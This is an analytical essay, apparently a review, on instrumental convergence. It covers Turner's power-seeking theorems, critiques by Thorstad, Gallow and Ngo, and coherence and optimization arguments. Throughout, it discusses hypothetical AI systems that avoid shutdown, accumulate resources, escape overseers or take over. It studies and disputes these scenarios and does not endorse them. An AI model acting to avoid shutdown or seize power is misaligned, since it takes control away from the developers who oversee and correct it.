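Gallow argues that this is still not a bias towards survival. In another of his examples, an agent can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow is also unsure that removing humanity would leave an agent with more choices, because dealing with other people requires many decisions. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false.

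### What a random agent cares about

Readers of Gallow's online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* raised a good objection. One argued that most agents with random goals would start by improving their technology or gathering resources, because this would give them more control later. Gallow replied that an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. He added that more plans start this way, which biases agents towards it, but these plans also leave more to chance, which biases agents against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that comparing complete plans two at a time is misleading, because nearly all the best plans may start with improving technology even if each one is no likelier to be better than any given plan that doesn't. To set both biases aside, the reader also changed the example so that everything was predictable and better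 technology did not increase the number of available actions.

A simpler case helps explain why they disagree. Suppose a traveller can walk to 10 nearby towns, each by 10 footpaths, or get a car and drive to any of 100 towns, including those 10, each by a single road. If the traveller cares only about the destination, and each town is equally likely to be the favourite, the traveller will need the car nine times in ten. But if the traveller might care about every detail of the journey, and how much each of the 200 possible trips appeals is independent of the rest, walking is as likely as driving.

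The result therefore depends heavily on Gallow's assumption of independence. Several readers found this assumption implausible, I think rightly, since an agent that likes one world will usually like others that closely resemble it. Developers mostly want AI systems for their results, so a useful system is likely to care about final outcomes more than Gallow's random agent does. Tarsney attaches utilities only to final outcomes, which is one reason he finds more truth in the thesis. But he has to leave out agents that object to certain means, as people do.

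### Goals that come from training

Developers do not choose goals at random. One of Gallow's readers argued that the only distribution of goals worth considering is the one training produces, and that this distribution is far from obviously dangerous.

Defenders of the argument for AI risk can use the same fact in reply. Many versions of the argument assume that companies will train systems to pursue large goals over long periods, because such systems would be valuable. Gallow's agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for extra resources, and collecting them would delay it. A system that has to maximize a company's profits over twenty years would have many uses for them. If training produces goals of the second kind, it hardly matters how agents with random goals would behave.

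Ngo accepted part of this reply in the comments on his post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*. He agreed that unbounded, large-scale goals lead to convergent means, but not that nearly all goals are like this. A reader answered that people had tried to think of safe goals for a superintelligence, and even "place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" had failed once they worked out the details. Ngo replied that he could want to put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe, even though nobody knew how to write that goal as a simple utility function.

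The reader then asked him to imagine waking up in a robot's body on another planet, where aliens much less intelligent than him were telling him to put a berry on a plate. He would surely escape and try to help people back on Earth. The example shows that a modest task does not make an agent safe if the agent also has larger goals. But it assumes that the agent has larger goals, which was the point in dispute.

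*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that two of the main stories about how AI systems might seize control depend on a similar assumption, that the systems will plan by looking for the best consequences. It argues that the case for this assumption is unconvincing. Carlsmith accepts that a system optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world. He hopes that developers can mostly avoid giving systems such goals, and can train them to follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue. Rejecting those opportunities would resemble Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, whatever he could do with the money. Carlsmith warns that a system with some long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its scruples do not quite rule out. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of systems that are smarter than people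 and have strange motives.

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney disagree about how much of the thesis is true, but none of them claims to have shown that advanced AI will be safe. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power does not rule out the most dangerous case, in which a system has ambitious long-term goals, a good chance of taking control, and no strong preference against doing so. He adds that precise probabilities are in a sense beside the point, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

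## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2019, Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, began to study mathematically what agents with random goals would do, before Tarsney and Gallow took up the question. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argued that a tendency to seek power could come from the structure of an agent's surroundings, even if the agent had no human instincts. This was a reply to researchers such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who had suggested that people who feared power-hungry machines were projecting those instincts onto them. The final version was published at a leading machine learning conference in 2021, and most later theorems about power-seeking build on it.

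### Power in a small world

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each step, an agent is in one of a finite number of states and collects that state's reward. It then takes an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward *k* steps away counts for γᵏ times its value, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues use agents with optimal policies to represent highly intelligent ones.

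In the main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it cannot return after choosing. In the right-hand room, it can move between two states and stay in either for as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can also move between two states, but it can stay in only one of them. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever.

The authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state *s*, they take the highest total the agent could earn from there under a reward function *R*, written V*(*s*), and average over many reward functions:

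Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, so the result stays finite for very patient agents.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down gets the shutdown state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can settle in the better of two states, and the higher of two rewards averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent has a power of about 7/12, because it can spend only half its time in one of the two states, even when that state has the higher reward.

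These figures depend on how one chooses the reward functions. If the only reward is for being shut down, shutdown has more power than either room. Turner and colleagues wanted to call such cases exceptional without assuming anything about how likely they are.

### Counting rearrangements

Their solution was to take a reward function's list of numbers and assign them to the states in every possible order. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. A claim is true for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if in every orbit it is true for at least as many reward functions as its opposite is.

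For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a region with three end states, and can stay in any of these four states forever. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of these, and one of the region's end states gets it in the other 18. The same is true of any four different numbers, so most reward functions favour the region.

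The first main result is that, for most reward functions, states with more options have more power. One state has at least as many options as another if, after the names of some pairs of states are swapped, the agent can do everything from the first that it could do from the second. By this definition, the right-hand room has at least as many options as the left-hand one. If a reward function gives the left-hand room more power, swapping the rewards of the paired states produces one that gives the right-hand room more power. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favour the left-hand room cannot outnumber those that favour the right-hand room.

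The second result is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose everything that could follow from going left has a renamed copy among the things that could follow from going right, and the agent can reach each set of outcomes only by going in that direction. Then going right is optimal for most reward functions.

Few realistic environments contain such exact copies. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result with weaker requirements for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Only the states and cycles where the agent could end up need to match. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. A robot cannot leave shutdown, so if it is not going to end up there, it must never enter. It can still pass through the middle of a room, because it can move on afterwards. In Pac-Man, where ghosts kill the player, most reward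 functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Seeking power is not always optimal, however. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner's follow-up to an early version of the work, gives the example of a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third. Graduates of the trade school can still go to college, so choosing it keeps all three careers open and gives the student more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the favourite, the student will go straight to college two times in three. Shah and Kosoy had pointed out a problem with Turner's interpretation of the first theorem, and Turner agreed that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought". The mathematics was correct, but it did not show that agents always head for the states with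 the most power.

### How many ways are there to be switched off?

The count also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. In the example with three end states, suppose the reward for shutdown and the reward for each end state are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

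Now suppose someone describes shutdown in more detail, as nine states in which the machine is off on different warehouse shelves. If the agent can choose its shelf and each shelf has an independent reward, nine of the twelve possible end states are shutdown states, and shutdown is best with probability 9/12. If all nine must have the same reward, because the agent doesn't care which shelf it is on, the probability is 1/4 again.

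| Description of the possible end states | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state, three states in the region | 1/4 |
| Nine shutdown states with independent rewards, three states in the region | 9/12 |
| Nine shutdown states that share one reward, three states in the region | 1/4 |
| One shutdown state, three states in the region that share one reward | 1/2 |

The first two rows describe the same physical situation. The theorems apply correctly to both, but they favour the region in one and shutdown in the other.

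Thorstad turns this into an objection by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can go directly from any state to any other, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a renamed copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the second result, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

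A defender of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then developers could remove the danger by telling every AI system about Dreamland. An argument for catastrophic risk needs a threat that is harder to fix. The defender could instead say that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If agents would treat thousands of Dreamland states much like a single shutdown state, then shutdown being a single state is poor evidence that they will avoid it.

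This second reply is better than he allows. Even if Dreamland's states must share a reward, shutdown is best only a quarter of the time, as the third row of the table shows. But the defender needs a reason to treat Dreamland as one outcome and the region as three. The natural reason is that people will mostly give AI systems goals that concern the outside world, and a system can change the world in more ways if it is running than if it is off or in Dreamland. This is a plausible assumption about goals, but it does not come from the theorems. The argument rests mostly on this assumption, since anyone who accepts it already has a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

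Gallow's dispute with his readers over what a random agent cares about depended on much the same point. Tarsney holds that theorems can give Bostrom's thesis only limited support if they need substantial assumptions about goals or surroundings.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad next objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument for AI risk requires the claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, which is the strongest of his three versions of instrumental convergence. A theorem about avoiding shutdown does not explain why a system would try to take over, though it is useful at a later step, against someone who says that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to.

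Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents with optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents, but they do not prove it. This is hard to prove with their definition of power, which covers any improvement in an agent's ability to achieve its goals. An agent that prepares carefully to save the whales is seeking power in this sense. So is the robot in one of their examples, which avoids breaking a vase because that would leave it with fewer options.

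I think the objection is correct, but an agent that avoids shutdown can be dangerous without wishing to rule. Developers rely on being able to stop a system that goes wrong, so an agent that prevents this has already taken some control from them. How much more it would take depends partly on what people do next. The theorems do not cover this, because other agents appear in the model only as part of the environment.

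An earlier theorem comes closer to the required premise. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described a universe divided into regions, with an agent that adds up the utility it gets from each and can move resources between them. The agent is willing to strip a region it doesn't care about, and prefers to strip any region whose resources would produce more utility elsewhere. If humanity lives in such a region, stripping it would be a disaster. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this is a familiar point about trade-offs between values, and has little to do with means that suit almost any goal. The conclusion depends on how much the agent values the region where people live.

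Thorstad's third objection is that the rearranged rewards are relevant only if the agent could easily have had them. An agent might value shutdown at 3, two states in the left-hand room at 2 each, and two in the right-hand room at 1 each. It would then shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would make it go right instead, but the real agent acts on the values it has.

He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and half the ways to assign these two values to the two actions favour robbery. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values favour a crime. Having more crimes available does not make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign values to actions at random. He thinks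 an intelligent system with a reasonable capacity for moral learning would not need much luck to avoid terrible values either.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that their count gives equal weight to every member of an orbit, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They thought designers might still struggle to specify a reward that did not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems do not measure how hard it is. Thorstad's earlier paper makes the complaint more strongly, arguing that theorems with no assumptions about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

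### Agents without optimal policies

The assumption that agents have optimal policies has odd consequences. One policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by the definition of power above, anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested measuring power by the policies an agent knows how to find.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its result covers any procedure that uses some settings, such as a reward function, to choose between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if any settings that favour A can be rearranged in *n* ways that favour B, and no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same settings. Every orbit, meaning the set of all rearrangements of some given settings, then contains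 at least *n* times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four, so *n* is 2. The theorem also applies to an agent that picks at random among all the outcomes it considers good enough, and to any other agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. It even applies to a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets a ghost catch Pac-Man only if the number is 1. That procedure has no goals, so a system can tend to "seek power" in this sense without wanting anything.

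Here too, the result depends on what one counts. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that all are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If changing the settings changes the agent's first move, at least four times as many settings favour a fatal move as favour the ladder. If it instead changes where the agent ends up, most settings favour survival, because a dead player can reach very few places.

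The theorem is therefore a warning only about retargetable systems, meaning those whose settings control final outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, could not learn to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of rewards could have sent its agent elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, could explore far more of the game, so changing the rewards for keys and swords could probably redirect its agent to many different places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want to use them for many tasks.

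They also list cases in which the theorem would not apply or would not be worrying, such as systems that are not retargetable and systems with good goals. Turner has given imitation as an example of a case where a system is not retargetable, since a system that copies people is biased towards what people do. Language models learn first by imitating human text and then partly from rewards, so it is unclear how well the theorem fits them. "Most" still refers to a count of settings, and Thorstad's objection to rearranged rewards applies to this theorem as well.

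### Agents that developers train

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines which goals an agent could still have after training has ruled out the rest. It assumes that the agent learns a goal during training and that a reward function can represent that goal. The remaining goals, called training-compatible, are all those for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal.

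An example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can either shut down or continue to *n* other states, each of which it can keep revisiting. It has never been in any of these states, so rearranging their rewards doesn't affect how well a goal fits its training. If a compatible goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the *n* states therefore gives another compatible goal. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly, so a sufficiently patient agent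 with the new goal will stay on. There are *n* such swaps for every goal that favours shutdown, and they all give different goals. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three states this is 3/4, as in the earlier example, and with 99 it is 99 percent.

This is an improvement because it takes into account everything the developers achieved during training. But Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, and two of them are very strong. They assume that the unfamiliar situation cannot lead back to any state the agent visited in training, and that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones, with equal probability.

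Training a neural network is not usually like picking at random from the functions that fit its training data. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems, out of 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers get most of the other sums wrong, so a random pick would almost certainly have failed, but the network learned to add.

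A defender can point out that the network's new problems resembled its old ones, whereas Krakovna and Kramar are concerned with situations unlike those in training. When conditions changed in CoinRun, the agent did pursue the wrong goal, but it ran to the end of the level, where it had earned rewards throughout training, rather than pursuing something arbitrary. If that is typical, predicting how an AI system will respond to shutdown requires knowing which goals training tends to produce, not just how many are compatible with it.

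The result also depends on *n*, which can change when someone divides the same situation into more or fewer states.

### Turner's change of mind

Ngo had made a more basic criticism in an online exchange with Turner about the early theorems. He thought it was a mistake to reason about optimal policies. The best possible brain for human reproduction, he said, would probably contain enormous amounts of knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help predict what people do. He argued that finding an optimal policy in a world like ours would take infinite computing power, and that the policy would be more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He said he could say something useful about AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, without knowing anything about optimal play.

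Turner answered that scientists often begin with a simple model, such as a spherical cow rolling downhill, and then add the details that matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications change what is being modeled. If the model works only when the cow has infinite weight, it seems to predict that the cow rolls downhill but really predicts that the cow swallows the hill. Turner also argued that if an agent can achieve most goals better by staying on, a fairly intelligent agent should be able to notice this without having an optimal policy. Ngo answered that the goals an agent learns may be very different from a typical reward function. For instance, neural networks might easily learn to follow rules of conduct but have difficulty learning to plan for outcomes.

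Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right, and that not listening to him had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less useful. He had come to believe the theorems rested on a misunderstanding of reward. In training, a reward mainly controls how strongly the learning procedure adjusts the network after each action. Such training may produce an agent that wants reward, or one that wants what its designers rewarded, but the mathematics doesn't imply either.

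By 2024 Turner was criticizing counting arguments in general. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he disputed the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more possible goals would lead them to scheme than not. He thought this was almost no evidence that they would scheme, and he described two of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

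He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan with their own utility function over the possibilities they can think of. He also considers the 2022 paper more likely than the first to apply to realistic systems. This seems a fair description of where the theorems are useful. If an AI system chooses among many outcomes in the world, shutdown will rule out most of them. But the theorems assume such a system, so they cannot settle whether training would produce one, which is what Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

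### Who overread the theorems

Turner's critics have not found a mistake in the proofs, and the papers do not present them as proof of a coming catastrophe. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power, and warned that trained systems rarely have optimal policies. But they also wrote that extremely patient agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, without repeating that "generally" referred to a count over rearranged rewards. Turner and Tadepalli predicted, based on some stated speculation about training, that advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking systems for most reward functions.

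One reader told Turner that they had often shown the first paper to researchers at DeepMind, because a formal conference paper was a better reference for that audience than Omohundro's essay. The paper probably was more persuasive, but its proof does not make Omohundro's prediction about real systems much more likely to be true, because it leaves out how those systems acquire their goals.

People have read too much into this theorem, as they did with Thom's when they took it to support a model of war. The paper's discussion of its results overstates the theorem somewhat, and so did anyone who cited it as proof that AI systems will probably resist shutdown. The theorem is still a good answer to LeCun, because the agents in the model have no human instincts, yet for most of their reward functions, in the paper's sense of "most", it is optimal to avoid being switched off.

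## Whether capable agents must maximize a utility function

Turner's theorems apply to agents that already have a reward or utility function. The main reason to expect future AI systems to have one, or at least to behave as if they did, is an older theorem about gambles, combined with arguments about agents that others can trick into losing money.

### Four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can describe everything an agent prefers. They considered lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a probability. The philosopher Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the four axioms that their theorem requires:

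- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to getting Y for certain, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

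An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose a chess program satisfies the axioms, and we assign a utility of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. We can then find the utility of a draw by offering the program a choice between a certain draw and a gamble that wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses. If the program is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, a draw has a utility of 0.7. The scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling every utility or adding five to each doesn't change the program's choices.

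The theorem makes it possible to describe an agent's preferences briefly. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to work out the agent's choice in every case. However, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that intelligent agents satisfy the axioms, or that an agent loses anything by violating them.

### The money pump

The argument that violations waste an agent's resources usually starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for each improvement. It owns A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent owns A again and is 3 dollars poorer. Since its preferences have not changed, it will make the same trades again and lose another 3 dollars. Omohundro's traveller, circling between three cities, wasted fuel in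 the same way.

Thornley traces the wider claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro offered a version of the theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Yudkowsky later described a large family of coherence theorems and compared them to many spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure. On this account, any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none.

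The remaining step is that very capable agents will not follow dominated strategies. Shah (2018) gave the reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* before criticizing what people conclude from it. If humans could see that a much smarter agent was following a dominated strategy, the agent could see it too, and would presumably fix the mistake if doing so was worth the trouble. Advanced AI systems should therefore look to us like expected utility maximizers.

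### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley checked the theorems people cite for this claim and found that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Neither does a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses. Suppose someone believes there is a 60 percent chance of rain and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 to get back $1. This shows a mistake in the person's probabilities, but it doesn't limit what they may prefer. The complete class theorem comes closest to the claim, since it links maximizing expected utility to avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes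 that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollar bills will take whichever pile gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make them prefer it. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

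A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album for both, and then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it might accept both and end up with only the egg. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. It gave up the egg with the dollar, which it prefers to the egg alone, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing does not go against its preferences, because it has none between the album and the egg.

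He proves that the rule works for any sequence of trades if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can work out what it would do later. An agent that doesn't meet the last two conditions may still lose money, but the fault then lies in its knowledge or reasoning, not necessarily in its preferences.

No utility function over the three possible outcomes describes this agent. If nobody has made it an earlier offer, it sometimes chooses the album over the egg and sometimes the egg over the album, and the same is true when the egg comes with a dollar. The album would therefore need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar. That would make the dollar worth nothing to the agent, but the agent always prefers to have it.

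Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose we can say how much an agent would pay for every possible swap, and nobody can pump money out of the agent. If it would pay to move from one world to a second and from the second to a third, then it would have to be paid to move from the third back to the first. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it rules out only circular preferences. Shah had also pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every swap.

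Shah and Thornley eventually agreed that no theorem derives expected utility maximization from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. Shah thought earlier writers had merely left out a condition, as people often do when they put mathematics into English, while Thornley thought they had made an error. Either way, the missing condition, completeness, matters because a capable agent might not meet it. Readers who thought the theorems covered every agent that avoids sure losses read too much into them.

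Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that critics need a more compelling case against completeness. But the people predicting that all capable agents will have complete preferences surely have the greater burden of proof. Training might give them an argument, since each reward is a single number and any two numbers can be compared. The trained system's own preferences could still be incomplete, for the same reason that its goal could differ from the one its designers rewarded.

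Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have a preferential gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they would not give anything up to bring about either. This approach would not work if capable agents had to have complete preferences.

### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

Even if every violation of the axioms could lead to a loss, a capable agent might not remove them all. Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, compares the benefits and drawbacks of removing them.

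Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Businesses survive this because running a money pump takes someone who knows the board's preferences, wants to exploit them, and can supply X, Y and Z at the right moments. People who cheat companies usually lie to them or know more about the market, and consistent preferences don't protect against either.

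Calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world also takes an impossible amount of computation, and an AI system might gain more by learning about finance than by making its preferences consistent. Bales adds that more intelligent agents are not reliably more consistent, citing evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do.

He also notes that nobody has found a sure-loss argument for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of disaster, and still pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may be unwise, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays. An AI system that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad could behave like this.

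Bales thinks a weaker claim may still hold. Pressure to perform well could make AI systems more like expected utility maximizers than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet and where mistakes have serious consequences. This claim is more plausible than the original but much less precise.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah's objection would apply even if capable agents satisfied every axiom. Take any agent, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Now define

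U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any agent that acted differently would score less, so it maximizes U perfectly whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Neither seems to have goals, and a trader has no obvious way to exploit either of them.

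A utility function can also describe the agent in the money pump, if it values owning A, then C, then B, then A again more than the 3 dollars the agent pays for the sequence. The trades are a loss only if we assume that the agent would rather keep its money and doesn't care about the order in which it owns things. A utility function over whole histories can also describe Thornley's agent, because it can take into account which offers the agent has refused.

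The result depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, an agent can clearly violate the axioms. But people care about things that no snapshot contains, such as whether someone kept a promise, and Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would concern only snapshots. If outcomes are whole histories, the claim that a system maximizes expected utility rules out no behaviour, and Shah called it "vacuous". Zeeman's war model had a similar weakness, because it could fit a nation becoming either more aggressive or more submissive.

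This also weakens a common argument that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. For example, a utility function is slightly wrong if it mistakenly approves of one history in which somebody stubs a toe, but following it would do little harm. The argument is more convincing for a system that pursues a simple, large-scale goal, but coherence arguments do not show that a system will have such a goal. Omohundro's original paper assumed such a goal by defining an artificial intelligence as something that has goals and tries to achieve them by acting in the world.

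Defenders have a good reply that training would tend to remove circular trading, even though that behaviour maximizes some utility function. Developers usually train AI systems by grading results, and a system that traded in circles would get worse grades. But this reply depends mainly on what developers reward and what systems learn from it, and very little on the theorem. Shah accepted that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but denied that anyone could infer goal-directedness from intelligence alone.

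Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes a position between these two. Grace defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that the disadvantages of incoherence push agents towards it without making it inevitable. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this force may be too weak to matter, and that it acts only on things that have preferences. Without an estimate of the force's strength, almost any amount of coherence in a real system would be consistent with Grace's view.

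### Simpler descriptions as a test

One way to rescue the claim is to require that the utility function help predict the system's behaviour. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, suggested calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximizer. The twitching robot would not qualify, because "it twitches" is shorter than any description of it as a maximizer. Shah's function U would not make a system qualify either, because writing U down requires listing everything the system would do.

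Yudkowsky had proposed a similar standard ten years before Shah's article. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he wrote that if a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to say that it wants to. To justify calling something an optimizer, an observer should use some of the evidence to infer what it prefers and how powerful it is, and then predict the rest of the evidence. The predictions have to improve enough to justify the added complexity of supposing a mind with preferences.

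This is a good answer to the triviality objection, because a system can fail the test. Nobody can compute the shortest program for predicting a complicated system, so in practice researchers have to compare a few rival models. The result may also depend on the observer. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a powerful enough mind could predict a human as a machine with moving parts and would not need to describe the human as having goals.

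### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization gives 10 bits to a process that produces the best of 1,024 possible outcomes. Reversing the ranking makes the same outcome the worst of the 1,024. Every outcome is then at least as good, so the process gets log₂(1), or 0, bits. The number therefore depends on how the outcomes are ranked and, as the chess example showed earlier, on how they are counted.

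Weighting outcomes by how likely they are without any optimization, instead of counting them equally, requires someone to supply those probabilities. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Measuring how much harder requires knowing how likely a taco would be to turn up anyway, and the reader argued that finding this default is the entire problem. The measure also ignores effort. If one button creates the best possible world and another produces a taco, pressing the first counts as far more optimization, although both are equally easy to press.

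*Towards Measures of Optimisation* began with the hope that researchers could formalize optimization as Shannon had formalized information, with a standard unit that works everywhere. It proposed improving on Yudkowsky's measure by including how much better one outcome is than another. But utilities have no natural scale, so a meaningful measure should not change when all of them are doubled. One version met this requirement by comparing every outcome with the worst one, but its results then depended heavily on the worst outcome, even if that outcome had no chance of happening. The article concluded that the search would continue.

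The measure also has a statistical problem. A reader of Yudkowsky's article pointed out that if any optimizer in a given situation would exert at least 100 bits of optimization, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer is present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The measure gives the probability of doing that well by chance, but to infer whether an optimizer is present, we also need to know how well one would have done.

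For a chess engine, one can rank the outcomes, choose a baseline such as random legal moves, and estimate the bits of optimization from many games. Researchers have no agreed set of outcomes for a language model that spends a day writing software, and they would get very different numbers depending on whether they compared it with random text, an older model or an average programmer. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems. He regarded the measure as an ideal, like perfect Bayesian reasoning, that is useful for thinking but doesn't provide a number to use in a forecast.

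### Flint's test by interference

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* is easier to apply because it concerns what happens when someone interferes with a system. A short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess will still arrive at 1.414 if someone changes the guess to 3 partway through. A satellite nudged out of its orbit does not return to it. Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a new target. Altering a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no similarly small change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

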